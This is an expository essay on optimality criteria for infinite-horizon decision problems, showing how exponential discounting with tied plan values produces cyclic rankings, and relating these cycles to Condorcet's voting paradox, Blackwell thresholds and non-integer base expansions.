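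In *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon*, Brock and Haurie (1976) proved that overtaking and weakly overtaking optimal paths exist without discounting under general convexity assumptions, and that optimal paths converge to an optimal steady state. These assumptions exclude many problems with a finite set of separate actions, so the result does not cover a typical Markov decision problem.

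Schochetman and Smith use the name efficiency for a different idea, found in Hubert Halkin's 1974 work on optimal control. A plan is efficient if, for every state it passes through, there is no cheaper way to reach that state by the same date. Any plan that no rival eventually leads must be efficient. If there were a cheaper way to reach the plan's state at date 50, the agent could take it and then continue as before. The saving would remain in the running total at every horizon from 50 on, so the altered plan would eventually lead the original. An efficient plan can still have a rival that eventually leads it, because two efficient plans can pass through different states and never meet. Schochetman and Smith value efficiency because efficient plans exist under mild conditions, whereas a criterion that is too strict may rule out every plan and one that is too loose may rule out almost none.

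By the 1980s the literature had several names for the same conditions and several conditions under the same name. Lynnell Stern's *Criteria of optimality in the infinite-time optimal control problem* (1984) put them in order, added some new ones and worked out which imply which. Roxin lists eight definitions from this work, and they come from three separate choices:

- An "overtaking" plan must be at least level with each rival eventually. With the word "sporadically" in front, it need only be at least level infinitely often.
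- "Catching up" in place of "overtaking" means that the plan may fall short by any positive amount, however small.
- "Uniformly" means that the same dates must work against all rivals at once.

In the alternating rankings, D and F are both sporadically overtaking optimal. They are uniformly so, since D is ahead of everything else at odd horizons and F is at even ones. E is not sporadically overtaking optimal, because D is ahead of it at every horizon. None of the three is overtaking optimal.

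Uniformity is a demanding condition. In the earlier example, an agent can stay for 0 or take a payoff of 1 and then lose 3 in every later period. When δ is between ½ and 1, every other plan eventually falls behind staying forever, because it takes the 1 in some period and is behind from the next period on. But at any horizon T, the plan that takes the 1 in period T is ahead of staying. Staying forever is therefore overtaking optimal in Stern's sense, although it is not the best plan at any horizon.

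Later authors kept changing the names, so the same term can mean quite different things in two papers.

| Condition on a plan | Name | Where |
|---|---|---|
| At least level eventually with every rival | overtaking optimal | Stern |
| Shortfall against every rival shrinks to nothing | catching up optimal | Stern |
| Shortfall against every rival shrinks to nothing | overtaking optimal | Schochetman and Smith |
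| No rival leads it eventually | sporadically overtaking optimal | Stern; Flesch and colleagues |
| No rival leads it eventually | repeatedly optimal | *Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* |
| No rival leads it eventually | overtaking optimal | *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* |
| No rival weakly overtakes it | strongly overtaking optimal | *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* |

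As before, "weakly overtakes" in the last row means that one option's discounted payoff is at least as high as the other's at every horizon from some point on, and strictly higher at infinitely many of them. Schochetman and Smith use "weak overtaking" for a condition that is much easier to meet.

Méder, Flesch and Peeters studied these comparisons for Markov decision problems with finitely many states. *Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* uses two notions of a strategy being favoured as horizons grow. It also distinguishes two senses of optimality, which Flesch and colleagues describe as outperforming all other strategies and not being outperformed by any. The paper defines several sets of optimal strategies, including one based on the overtaking criterion of Ramsey and von Weizsäcker, and examines how the sets are related and when they are non-empty. Méder, Flesch and Peeters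 conjectured that under discounting there is always a strategy that no other strategy leads eventually.

*Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* also connects these sets to work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1983) on limits of strategies. One finds a best plan for each finite horizon T and checks whether its choice in each period settles down as T grows. If so, the settled choices form a plan for the infinite horizon. In the example of taking 1 and then losing 3 per period, the best plan for horizon T waits until period T. The limit plan therefore waits forever, and it eventually leads every other plan.

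However, the limit of best plans for longer and longer horizons is not always a good plan. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent can take a payoff of 1 once, in any period, and gets 0 in all other periods. Waiting until period T to take the payoff is a best plan for horizon T, since taking it earlier gives the same total. But in the limit of these plans, the agent never takes the payoff, and any plan in which the agent does take it has a higher total at every horizon from that date on.

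## How exponential discounting produces a cycle in a decision tree

The alternating rankings of D, E and F break transitivity, but these plans do not yet have payoffs. Exponential discounting can produce these rankings, or any other sequence of rankings, as long as all the plans have the same full discounted value. Plans A to F and their payoffs are constructed illustrations, not published examples.

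### The leader has the least still to come

A plan's full discounted value w₁ is its running total V_T plus the payoffs after T. All of those later payoffs carry the factor δ^T, and taking it out leaves the continuation value w_(T+1). Therefore

V_T = w₁ − δ^T · w_(T+1).

If plans X and Y have the same w₁, it drops out when one subtracts their running totals:

V_T(X) − V_T(Y) = δ^T · [w_(T+1)(Y) − w_(T+1)(X)].

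The factor δ^T is positive, so it affects the size of the gap but not which plan is ahead. As with the steady and alternating plans, the plan with the smallest continuation value after T is ahead at T.

For any way of weighting periods, a plan's total through period T is its full value minus the weighted value of its remaining payoffs, so the leading plan has the least remaining value as seen from period 1. Under exponential discounting, this remaining value is exactly δ^T times what the agent would think the remaining payoffs worth on arriving at period T+1. So if a plan runs through a set of states and depends only on the current one, its continuation value also depends only on that state, and the plans' current states determine which plan leads.

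### Choosing the rankings first

Continuation values in neighbouring periods satisfy w_t = x_t + δ·w_(t+1), because the value from today on is today's payoff plus the discounted value from tomorrow on. Normally, this equation is used to find values from known payoffs. Flesch and colleagues use a version of it, with normalised payoffs, to identify optimal actions. An action is optimal in a state if its payoff and the discounted value of the next state together give the best value attainable from that state.

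One can also use the equation in the other direction, by choosing the continuation values and solving for the payoffs:

x_t = w_t − δ·w_(t+1).

That gives a recipe for n plans and any desired ranking at each horizon:

1. Choose one number w₁ as the full value of every plan.
2. At each horizon T, set w_(T+1) to 0 for the plan that should lead, 1 for the plan that should come next, and so on up to n−1 for the plan that should come last. Plans that should be level get the same number.
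3. Compute each plan's payoffs from the equation.

To check that this works, add up the payoffs to horizon T:

V_T = (w₁ − δw₂) + δ(w₂ − δw₃) + … + δ^(T−1)(w_T − δw_(T+1)).

Each continuation value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only w₁ − δ^T·w_(T+1) remains. The plan with w_(T+1) = 0 therefore ranks first, the plan with w_(T+1) = 1 ranks second, and so on, as intended. As T grows, δ^T·w_(T+1) shrinks to zero because w_(T+1) is never more than n−1, so every plan has full value w₁.

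The chosen values must stay bounded, or at least grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them. Suppose δ = ½ and someone chooses the continuation values 1, 2, 4, 8, …. The equation then gives payoffs of 1 − ½·2 = 0, 2 − ½·4 = 0, and 0 in every later period. The plan is assigned a value of 1 even though it never pays anything, because each period's value comes entirely from the discounted value assigned to the next.

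The recipe works for any δ between 0 and 1 and any finite number of plans. But the payoffs depend on δ, so plans built to tie at one discount factor will generally not tie at another.

The recipe also works in a simple decision problem. Three states and a starting point are enough for three plans. The states are called 0, 1 and 2 after their continuation values, and the agent can move from any state to any state, including its current one. The payoff for moving from state j to state k must be j − δk. At δ = ½ the payoffs are as follows.

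| | to state 0 | to state 1 | to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| from state 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| from state 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The discounted value of the agent's payoffs from state 2 is 2, whatever route it takes. If it stays there forever, it receives 1 each period, which is worth 2. If it goes to state 0 and stays there, it receives 2 once and then nothing, which is also worth 2.

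At the root, the agent can enter state 0 for a payoff of 1, state 1 for 0.5, or state 2 for 0. Every plan is then worth exactly 1, and by moving between the states, the agent can give a plan any sequence of positions in the ranking.

The same small problem shows why the agent still has a defensible plan despite the cycles. A plan that enters state 0 and stays there collects 1 at once and nothing afterwards, so its running total is 1 at every horizon. No continuation value in this problem is below 0, so no plan's running total exceeds 1. Flesch and colleagues generalise this idea in their existence proof by making the plan enter a loop through the least valuable state that an optimal plan can keep revisiting.

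### Three plans that rotate

The rotating example uses three of the nine moves, from state 0 to state 2, from 2 to 1, and from 1 back to 0. These moves form a loop that pays −1, 1.5 and 1 in that order. The decision tree has one choice, at the root, with three branches:

- A pays 1 and enters the loop where the next payoff is −1.
- B pays 0.5 and enters the loop where the next payoff is 1.
- C pays 0 and enters the loop where the next payoff is 1.5.

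After that there is nothing left to decide, and each branch continues as a single path.

| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | −1, 1.5, 1 repeating |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1, −1, 1.5 repeating |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.5, 1, −1 repeating |

To check the values directly, let v be the value of the loop just before the payoff of −1. One turn of the loop is worth −1 + ½·1.5 + ¼·1 = 0, and the loop starts again three periods later. So v = 0 + v/8, which gives v = 0. Just before the payoff of 1, the loop is worth 1 + ½·0 = 1, and just before the payoff of 1.5, it is worth 1.5 + ½·1 = 2. The full values are therefore 1 + ½·0 for A, 0.5 + ½·1 for B and 0 + ½·2 for C, which all equal 1.

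The running totals give a different ranking at each of the first three horizons.

| Horizon | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1 | C, A, B |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.875 | A, B, C |

At horizon 4 all three plans are back at the points where they entered the loop, so their rankings repeat from there. The top-ranked plan's total is always 1. At horizon T, the second-ranked plan's total is lower by 1/2^T, and the last plan's is lower by twice as much.

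A leads B at horizons 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. B leads C at horizons 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and so on, and C leads A at horizons 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and so on. Each list is infinite, so under the rule "better if ahead at infinitely many horizons", A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

The example uses only ordinary ingredients. The agent discounts exponentially and makes one choice among three branches, with no uncertainty and only five different payoff values. The cycle doesn't depend on the occasional loss either. Adding 1 to every payoff and doubling the result gives a loop that pays 0, 5 and 4, with first payoffs of 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Every plan is now worth 6. Both changes affect all three plans equally, so their order at each horizon stays the same.

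For a general δ, the same design has a loop that pays −2δ, 2−δ and 1, and the first payoffs are 1 for A, 1−δ for B and 1−2δ for C. At δ = 0.9, the loop pays −1.8, 1.1 and 1, and the branches start with 1, 0.1 and −0.8. The gap between the best plan and the worst at horizon T is 2δ^T. At horizon 20, this is about 0.24 if δ is 0.9, but only about 0.000002 if δ is ½. The ranking rotates in the same way for the more patient agent, but the objection that the leads soon become tiny is weaker at δ = 0.9 than at δ = ½.

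### Payoffs for the alternating rankings

The order is D, E, F at odd horizons and F, D, E at even ones. The recipe therefore gives continuation values that alternate between 0 and 1 for D, 1 and 2 for E, and 2 and 0 for F. At δ = ½, these values lead to the following payoffs:

| Plan | Period 1 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | −0.5, 1 repeating |
| E | 0.5 | 0, 1.5 repeating |
| F | 0 | 2, −1 repeating |

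All three plans are worth 1, and their running totals show the two orders taking turns.

| Horizon | D | E | F | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | D, E, F |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | F, D, E |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | D, E, F |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.875 | 1 | F, D, E |

D's lead over E at horizon T is always 1/2^T, since E's continuation value is always larger by 1.

The lead can also alternate without discounting. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems* (Jonsson, 2017) varies an example by Denardo and Miller in which an agent chooses once and then alternates between two states. One action yields 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and the other yields c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where c is fixed. The first stream's total payoff is ahead by 2−c at odd horizons and behind by c at even ones, so for any c between 0 and 2, each stream leads infinitely often.

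A third plan turns this into a cycle. Take c = 1, and add a stream that pays 1.5 in the first period and then 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The running totals of the three streams are

- 2, 2, 4, 4, … for the stream that starts with 2,
- 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, … for the stream that starts with 1.5,
- 1, 3, 3, 5, … for the stream that starts with 1.

These streams follow the same alternating rankings as D, E and F. But the stream that starts with 1.5 is now worse than the one that starts with 2, since it pays less in the first period and the same in every later period. It still leads the stream that starts with 1 at every odd horizon, and the stream that starts with 1 leads the one that starts with 2 at every even horizon.

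Exponential discounting excludes this kind of cycle. A plan that pays less than another in one period and never pays more has a lower full value, so the two cannot tie. Discounting also makes the lead alternate for fewer payoffs. At δ = ½, Jonsson's two streams have equal value only if c is exactly 4/3, whereas without discounting the lead alternates for any c between 0 and 2.

### Counting the horizons

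In the rotating example, B also leads A infinitely often, at horizons 2, 5, 8 and so on. In the other two pairs, each plan likewise leads the other infinitely often, so the relation contains both the cycle from A to B to C to A and its reverse. An agent that looks only at whether a plan leads infinitely often has no reason to pick one direction over the other.

Plan A is ahead of B at two of every three horizons, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. An agent that prefers whichever of two plans is ahead at the majority of horizons therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever of the three it picks, it strictly prefers another.

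The continuation values repeat in the order 2, 1, 0, and this order determines the direction of the cycle. A is always one step further along in the sequence than B, B is one step further than C, and C is one step further than A. In each pair, the plan that is further along has less still to come when the step between them is from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and more only when it is from 0 to 2. It therefore leads the other plan two times out of three.

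D, E and F form a cycle under the "infinitely often" rule but not under a majority rule. D leads E at every horizon, but E leads F at only half of them, and F leads D at only half. A majority rule therefore ranks D above E and ties the other two pairs.

A stricter threshold, such as three quarters of all horizons, removes the cycle of A, B and C, but other cycles remain possible. For example, take ten plans with δ = ½ and a repeating loop of payoffs that falls from 5 to 1 in steps of 0.5 and then drops to −4.5. The loop's continuation values fall from 9 to 0 in steps of 1 before returning to 9. If each plan is one step further round the loop than the next, each leads the next at nine of every ten horizons, and the tenth leads the first just as often.

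With n plans, the highest share of horizons that every step of a cycle can reach is (n−1)/n. At each horizon the running totals rank the plans, so at least one step of the cycle fails there, and the shares for the n steps add up to at most n−1. A threshold above two thirds therefore rules out cycles among three plans, but any threshold below 100% allows a cycle if there are enough plans.

### Horizons as voters

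The one-way cycle has the same structure as a voting paradox the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward illustrates the paradox with three islanders who vote on how they would prefer to die. If A stands for snake bite, B for drowning and C for an arrow, each islander's ranking matches the order of the plans at one third of the horizons.

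| Islander | Ranking | Horizons with the matching order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | snake bite, drowning, arrow | 1, 4, 7, … |
| 2 | drowning, arrow, snake bite | 2, 5, 8, … |
| 3 | arrow, snake bite, drowning | 3, 6, 9, … |

Of three islanders, two prefer snake bite to drowning, two prefer drowning to an arrow, and two prefer an arrow to snake bite. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, even though no islander's own preferences are. Similarly, the ranking of the plans at any single horizon has no cycle, but A beats B at most horizons, B beats C at most horizons, and C beats A at most horizons.

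One person's criteria can produce a cycle just as voters' preferences can. Edward recounts a case from Johanna Thoma, who compares three flats she can afford by size, view and commute. The small flat has 40 square metres, a garden view and a 5-minute commute. The medium one has 70 square metres, a view of a skyline, a lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute. The large one has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. Thoma prefers the medium flat to the small one, the large one to the medium one, and the small one to the large one. She explains each preference by weighing the advantages, but counting criteria gives the same result, because each preferred flat is better on two of the three.

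Edward thinks the islanders' cyclic group preferences do not seem irrational, because each islander's own preferences are consistent and the voting rule is fair. I don't think this defence carries over well to horizons. Fairness is a reason to give each person one vote, but it is no reason to give each horizon equal weight. It is also hard to compare how strongly two people feel, whereas the leads at different horizons are all in the same discounted units. B leads A by 0.5 at horizon 2, while A leads B by 0.125 at horizon 3 and by 0.0625 at horizon 4. A wins two of these three horizons, although B's one lead is larger than A's two leads combined.

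There are infinitely many horizons, so "most" needs a definition. The usual method is to take the share of horizons up to date N at which X leads Y, and find its limit as N grows. Mathematicians call this limit the asymptotic density, or limiting frequency, of the set of horizons at which X leads Y. A leads B at 1/2 of the first two horizons, 3/4 of the first four and 3/5 of the first five, and the share approaches 2/3.

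The limit depends on the order in which we count the horizons. Odd and even horizons each make up half of the total in their natural order. If we counted them as 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on, with two even horizons for each odd one, two thirds would be even. Dates have a natural order, but an infinite set of voters may not.

This complicates one of the best-known arguments for majority rule. May's theorem shows that with two options and finitely many voters, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to every change of vote in the right direction. In *May's Theorem with an infinite population*, Fey (2004) considered three ways of extending the equal treatment of voters to an infinite electorate. Fey settled on bounded anonymity, which makes it possible to measure almost all sets of voters by their asymptotic density.

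*May's theorem in an infinite setting* (Surekha and Rao, 2010) proves a version of the theorem for a countably infinite set of voters, using groups of voters that have an asymptotic density. Majority rule is again the only rule that meets the conditions, one of which is that null coalitions are irrelevant. If horizons are the voters and density is the measure, horizons 10, 100, 1,000 and so on form a null coalition, because their share of all horizons approaches zero. Leading only at those horizons therefore doesn't make a plan the winner under majority rule, though it does under the "infinitely often" rule.

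These theorems support the majority rule for one pair of plans at a time, but Condorcet's paradox shows that its results for three pairs may be intransitive.

Sometimes the share of horizons at which X leads never settles. Suppose X leads Y at horizon 1, Y leads at 2 and 3, X leads from 4 to 7, Y leads from 8 to 15, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The recipe gives discounted payoffs that produce this pattern. X's share is 5/7 after horizon 7 but 1/3 after horizon 15, and it keeps moving between about two thirds and one third forever, so the majority rule can't rank X and Y.

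One way to force an answer is to use a diffuse charge, which gives every set of dates a weight between 0 and 1 and each single date a weight of zero. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses diffuse charges to average payoffs over time. Some charges match the limiting frequency wherever it exists, but two such charges can still give different weights, such as 2/3 and 1/3, to the set of horizons at which X leads. The choice between X and Y would then depend on an arbitrary choice of charge.

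A definite probability for each stopping date avoids these difficulties, and it does not require all horizons to count equally. Suppose that δ measures only impatience and that after each period the plan survives with probability q. The plan then stops at horizons 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities in the ratio 1 : q : q², and the same ratio holds in every later block of three. The probability that one plan is ahead when the process stops is

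- (1 + q²)/(1 + q + q²) for A over B,
- (1 + q)/(1 + q + q²) for B over C,
- (q + q²)/(1 + q + q²) for C over A.

At q = 0.9, these are about 67%, 70% and 63%. If an agent prefers whichever plan is more likely to be ahead at the end, its preferences therefore form a one-way cycle, even though every stopping date has an ordinary probability.

The cycle exists whenever q + q² is greater than 1, or when q is above about 0.618. Below that value, horizons 1, 4, 7 and so on carry more than half of the probability. They all have the order A, B, C, so that order determines every comparison.

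An agent that ranks plans by their expected discounted total at the stopping date has no cycle, even at q = 0.9. At δ = ½ the expected totals are about 0.94 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.87 for C. C is more likely than A to be ahead at the end, but A leads by a full unit if the plan stops after one period, and C never leads A by more than a quarter of a unit.

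## When such cycles can occur and how fragile they are

Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 ends the rotating cycle of A, B and C. The three plans are then no longer worth exactly the same, and from horizon 8 on their order is always C, B, A. Every cycle under exponential discounting with bounded payoffs depends on an exact tie in value. Cycles without such ties are possible if there is no discounting, if payoffs grow fast enough to cancel it, or if the weights on later periods fall slowly.

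### Unequal values settle every long horizon

Suppose X's full discounted value exceeds Y's by g, and the two plans' payoffs in the same period never differ by more than D. The payoffs after horizon T can then change the difference between the totals by at most δ^T · D/(1−δ), so

V_T(X) − V_T(Y) ≥ g − δ^T · D/(1−δ).

The last term shrinks to zero, so X is ahead at every horizon after some point. If δ = 0.9, payoffs differ by at most 10, and the difference in value is only 0.01, X is permanently ahead from horizon 88 at the latest.

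So if X leads Y at infinitely many horizons, X's full value must be at least as high as Y's. In a cycle, A's value is at least B's, B's is at least C's, and so on back to A, so all the values must be equal. The one-way cycles under majority rule also require equal values, because a plan that leads at a majority of horizons leads at infinitely many.

The argument works for any fixed weights on periods, as long as their sum is finite. An example is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies the same extra reduction to every period after the first and is otherwise exponential.

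A tie is necessary for a cycle but does not guarantee one. In the earlier two-state example, staying and moving immediately tie at δ = ½, yet staying leads at every horizon.

### The rotating plans at other discount factors

A's payoff minus B's is 0.5 in the first period and then −2, 2.5, −0.5, repeating. B's payoff minus C's is 0.5 and then −0.5, −2, 2.5, repeating. If we keep these payoffs and let δ vary, the differences in full value are

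A − B = (½ − δ)(1 − δ)² / (1 − δ³),

B − C = 2(½ − δ)(½ + δ)(1 − δ) / (1 − δ³).

For δ between 0 and 1, every factor except ½ − δ is positive, so both differences are positive when δ < ½, zero when δ = ½ and negative when δ > ½.

| δ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.744 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.199 | 1.219 | 1.332 |

A has the highest first payoff and C the lowest, so an impatient agent does best with A and a patient one with C. The cycle exists only at δ = ½.

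When δ is close to ½ but not equal to it, the lead still changes at early horizons. A is last ahead of B at horizon 7 when δ = 0.51, and at horizon 10 when δ = 0.501. Bringing δ ten times closer to ½ adds only about three horizons because the leads halve each period. Nobody can measure a discount factor precisely enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.501, so an agent could never be sure from measurement alone that it faced this cycle.

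Small changes in payoffs have the same effect. If A's first payoff rises by 0.01 and δ stays at ½, A is ahead of both other plans from horizon 7 on.

### Ties between the best plans

A strategy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest number such that, at any discount factor above it, every optimal strategy is also Blackwell optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision problem has such a threshold and distinguishes it from the discount factor above which a particular Blackwell optimal strategy is always optimal.

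For example, one plan might pay 1, −4, 4 and then nothing, while another never pays anything. The first plan's value at discount factor δ is 1 − 4δ + 4δ² = (1 − 2δ)², which is never negative, so the plan is optimal at every discount factor. But the plan that pays nothing ties with it at δ = ½, so the Blackwell threshold is ½ rather than 0.

The threshold exists because the value of a stationary strategy is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The values of two such strategies are therefore equal either for every δ or at only finitely many, as Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. Since there are finitely many stationary strategies, there is a last δ below 1 at which two of their values cross.

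Flesch and colleagues use the threshold to rule out ties between different streams. Suppose two strategies in a deterministic problem are both optimal at some δ above the threshold. They are then both optimal at every δ between the threshold and 1, so their payoff streams x and y satisfy

(x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂)δ + (x₃ − y₃)δ² + … = 0

throughout that interval. The left side is a power series, a polynomial with infinitely many terms, and it converges for all δ below 1 because the payoffs are bounded. Such a series can equal zero on a whole interval only if every coefficient is zero. The two strategies therefore pay the same in every period, and neither ever leads the other.

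The same reasoning applies below the threshold. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary strategy. The full set of optimal actions is also constant within each segment, except at finitely many values of δ. Two strategies that are both optimal at any other δ stay tied over an interval, so their payoff streams must be identical. In a finite deterministic problem, different streams can therefore tie for best at only finitely many discount factors.

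Some of those ties are unavoidable. Values change continuously with δ, so at any δ where the best stream changes, the old and new best streams must have equal value. The rotating cycle occurs at such a point, δ = ½, with A best below it and C best above it.

*Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons* reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of discounted problems with finitely many choices at each date. If the optimal strategy is eventually cyclic, it is unique for almost all interest rates. A planner can then find the right first decision by solving a finite problem with a long enough horizon.

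The Blackwell threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose the agent can stay for 100 per period, or move once for 0 and then receive 101 per period. The two plans tie at δ = 100/101, or about 0.990. With payoffs of 1,000 and 1,001, they tie at about 0.999. A general bound on the threshold therefore requires limits on the payoffs, and Allamigeon and colleagues assume integers of limited size. Even then, according to earlier work they review, 1/(1 − threshold) can grow faster than any power of the number of states in deterministic problems. They improve on the known bounds, but a gap remains between the best upper and lower bounds for the deterministic case.

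### Many plans with the same total

Ties are far more common among plans that are not optimal. For example, an agent might have one state and two actions, one paying 0 and the other 1. Always taking the 1 is the only optimal plan at every positive δ, so the threshold is 0. The other plans are the remaining sequences of 0s and 1s, and when δ is above ½, huge numbers of them have the same value.

Number theorists study the same sequences as expansions of numbers in a base that need not be an integer, where the base is 1/δ and the payoffs are the digits. At δ = ½ this is ordinary binary notation, in which a number has at most two expansions. For a larger δ, an agent that passes up a payoff of 1 can more than make up for it later, because a payoff of 1 in every later period is worth δ/(1−δ) in total, which is greater than 1.

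To illustrate, suppose an agent withdraws either 0 or 1 from a savings fund each period, and the remainder grows by a factor of 1/δ before the next period. If the agent eventually uses the whole fund, the discounted value of its withdrawals equals the initial balance, and the balance at any date is the plan's continuation value. The agent can withdraw 1 if the balance is at least 1. It can withdraw 0 and still use the whole fund later if the balance is at most δ/(1−δ), because a larger balance would grow too large for withdrawals of 1 per period to use up. If the balance is between 1 and δ/(1−δ), the agent can do either without changing the discounted value of its withdrawals.

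If δ² + δ > 1, meaning δ is above about 0.618, a balance below 1 cannot grow past this range in a single step. The agent can therefore always return to the range, where it again has two ways to continue. Repeating this choice forever gives as many plans as there are points on a line. Erdös, Joó and Komornik (1990) proved this in *Characterization of the unique expansions 1 = Σq^(−n_i) and related problems* for every total strictly between 0 and the maximum. *On the average growth exponent for beta-expansions* (2008) adds that the number of ways to begin such a plan grows exponentially with the length of the beginning. *Non-uniform expansions of real numbers* (2019) extends the result to two different factors, β₀ ≥ β₁, when β₁² + β₀ > 1.

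For the other discount factors above ½, Sidorov proved the slightly weaker result that almost every total has a continuum of sequences, meaning that the exceptions together have zero length on the number line. Dajani, de Vries and colleagues (2010) recall this result in *Optimal expansions in non-integer bases*.

Dajani and colleagues also asked whether one of the sequences with a given total is never behind any of the others. The only candidate is the greedy sequence, which takes a 1 whenever the total allows it. It is never behind, whatever the total, if δ solves δ + δ² = 1, δ + δ² + δ³ = 1 and so on. These solutions are about 0.618, 0.544, 0.519 and further values approaching ½. At every other δ between ½ and 1, almost no total has a sequence that is never behind.

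At δ = 0.7, for example, the stream 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … is worth 1.19. The greedy stream with that value has a 1 in period 1 and its next 1 only in period 6. It is ahead at horizons 1 and 2 but behind at every later one, because the other stream reaches its full value of 1.19 by horizon 3.

Payoffs of 0 and 1 are enough for a full cycle. With a fund of 5 and δ = 0.9, the usable balance lies between 0 and 10. Withdrawals lower the balance and skipped periods raise it, so the agent can keep it between 1 and 3, 4 and 6, or 7 and 9, and can move it from one range to another. Three plans can each occupy one of these ranges and repeatedly swap ranges. The plan with the lowest balance has withdrawn the most and is ahead, so the swaps can produce the orders A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, repeating forever.

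A cycle like this is harmless for an agent that can take a 1 in every period, since always taking the 1 eventually leads all three plans. But for the owner of the fund, the three plans are among the best available. They tie because the interest rate matches the discount factor, which gives every schedule that uses up the fund the same value. The example doesn't contradict the result for finite problems, since the fund's balance can take infinitely many values and so the problem has infinitely many states.

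However, any given pair of plans ties only rarely. The difference between the discounted values of two distinct streams is a nonzero power series in δ, which can equal zero at only finitely many points below any bound less than 1. If δ changes slightly and the streams stay the same, a tied pair will usually stop being tied, although each plan will generally tie with other plans instead.

### Cycles that survive small changes

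Without discounting, A, B and C can take turns in the lead by margins that never shrink. A pays 2, then repeats −2, 1, 1. B pays 1, then repeats 1, −2, 1. C pays 0, then repeats 1, 1, −2. Their running totals are as follows.

| Horizons | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 2, 5, 8, … | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A |
| 3, 6, 9, … | 1 | 0 | 2 | C, A, B |

As δ approaches 1, the discounted design becomes this one, apart from an extra 1 in each plan's first payoff. The gap between the best and worst plans is now always 2 instead of 2δ^T.

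A one-off bonus no longer has to break the cycle. If A's first payoff rises by 0.5, C still leads A at horizons 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on, and the other two comparisons in the cycle also survive. The same is true of any one-off change to A smaller than 1. But if A's payoff rises by 0.01 in every period, the gains accumulate until A permanently leads the other two plans. The cycle therefore still requires all three plans to have the same average payoff per period.

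The totals in the table can also arise under discounting if payoffs grow quickly enough. Dividing each payoff in period t by δ^(t−1) cancels the discount, and Schochetman and Smith use this method to turn undiscounted examples into discounted ones. At δ = ½, A would pay 2, −4, 4, 8, −32, 32, 64, .... The running discounted totals would never settle, so none of the three plans would have a full discounted value. Totals that never settle in this way require payoffs that grow without limit, so they cannot occur in a finite Markov decision problem. Unlimited growth is not enough, however. If payoffs grow by 5% per period and δ = 0.9, their discounted sizes still shrink by 5.5% per period, and a cycle again needs a tie in full value.

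Hyperbolic discounting allows lasting reversals with bounded payoffs. Suppose period t has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures how quickly the weights fall. These weights shrink to zero, but so slowly that their sum is infinite. The weights from period N to period 2N add up to about (ln 2)/k, or 0.69/k, however large N is. Successive runs of good or bad payoffs can therefore keep their influence if each is twice as long as the one before.

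To build a cycle, take k = 1 and stretch the undiscounted payoffs over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … periods. A pays 2 for one period, −2 for two, 1 for four, 1 for eight, −2 for sixteen, and so on. B and C follow their own patterns in the same blocks. At the ends of the first five blocks, the weighted totals are:

| Horizon | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | A, B, C |
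| 3 | −0.17 | 1.08 | 0.58 | B, C, A |
| 7 | 0.47 | −0.19 | 1.22 | C, A, B |
| 15 | 1.13 | 0.48 | −0.11 | A, B, C |
| 31 | −0.22 | 1.15 | 0.57 | B, C, A |

The order keeps rotating, and at the end of every block neighbouring plans are at least half a unit apart. This is possible because the weights in hyperbolic discounting have an infinite sum, not because of the preference reversals it is best known for. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also produces those reversals, but its weights have a finite sum.

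### Requiring a minimum lead

An agent could ignore tiny leads by calling X better than Y only if X is ahead by more than some fixed margin at infinitely many horizons. This rule removes every cycle under exponential discounting with bounded payoffs. The plans in such a cycle have equal values, so the gaps between them shrink to zero and eventually stay below the margin. In the rotating example with a margin of 0.01, no lead counts after horizon 7.

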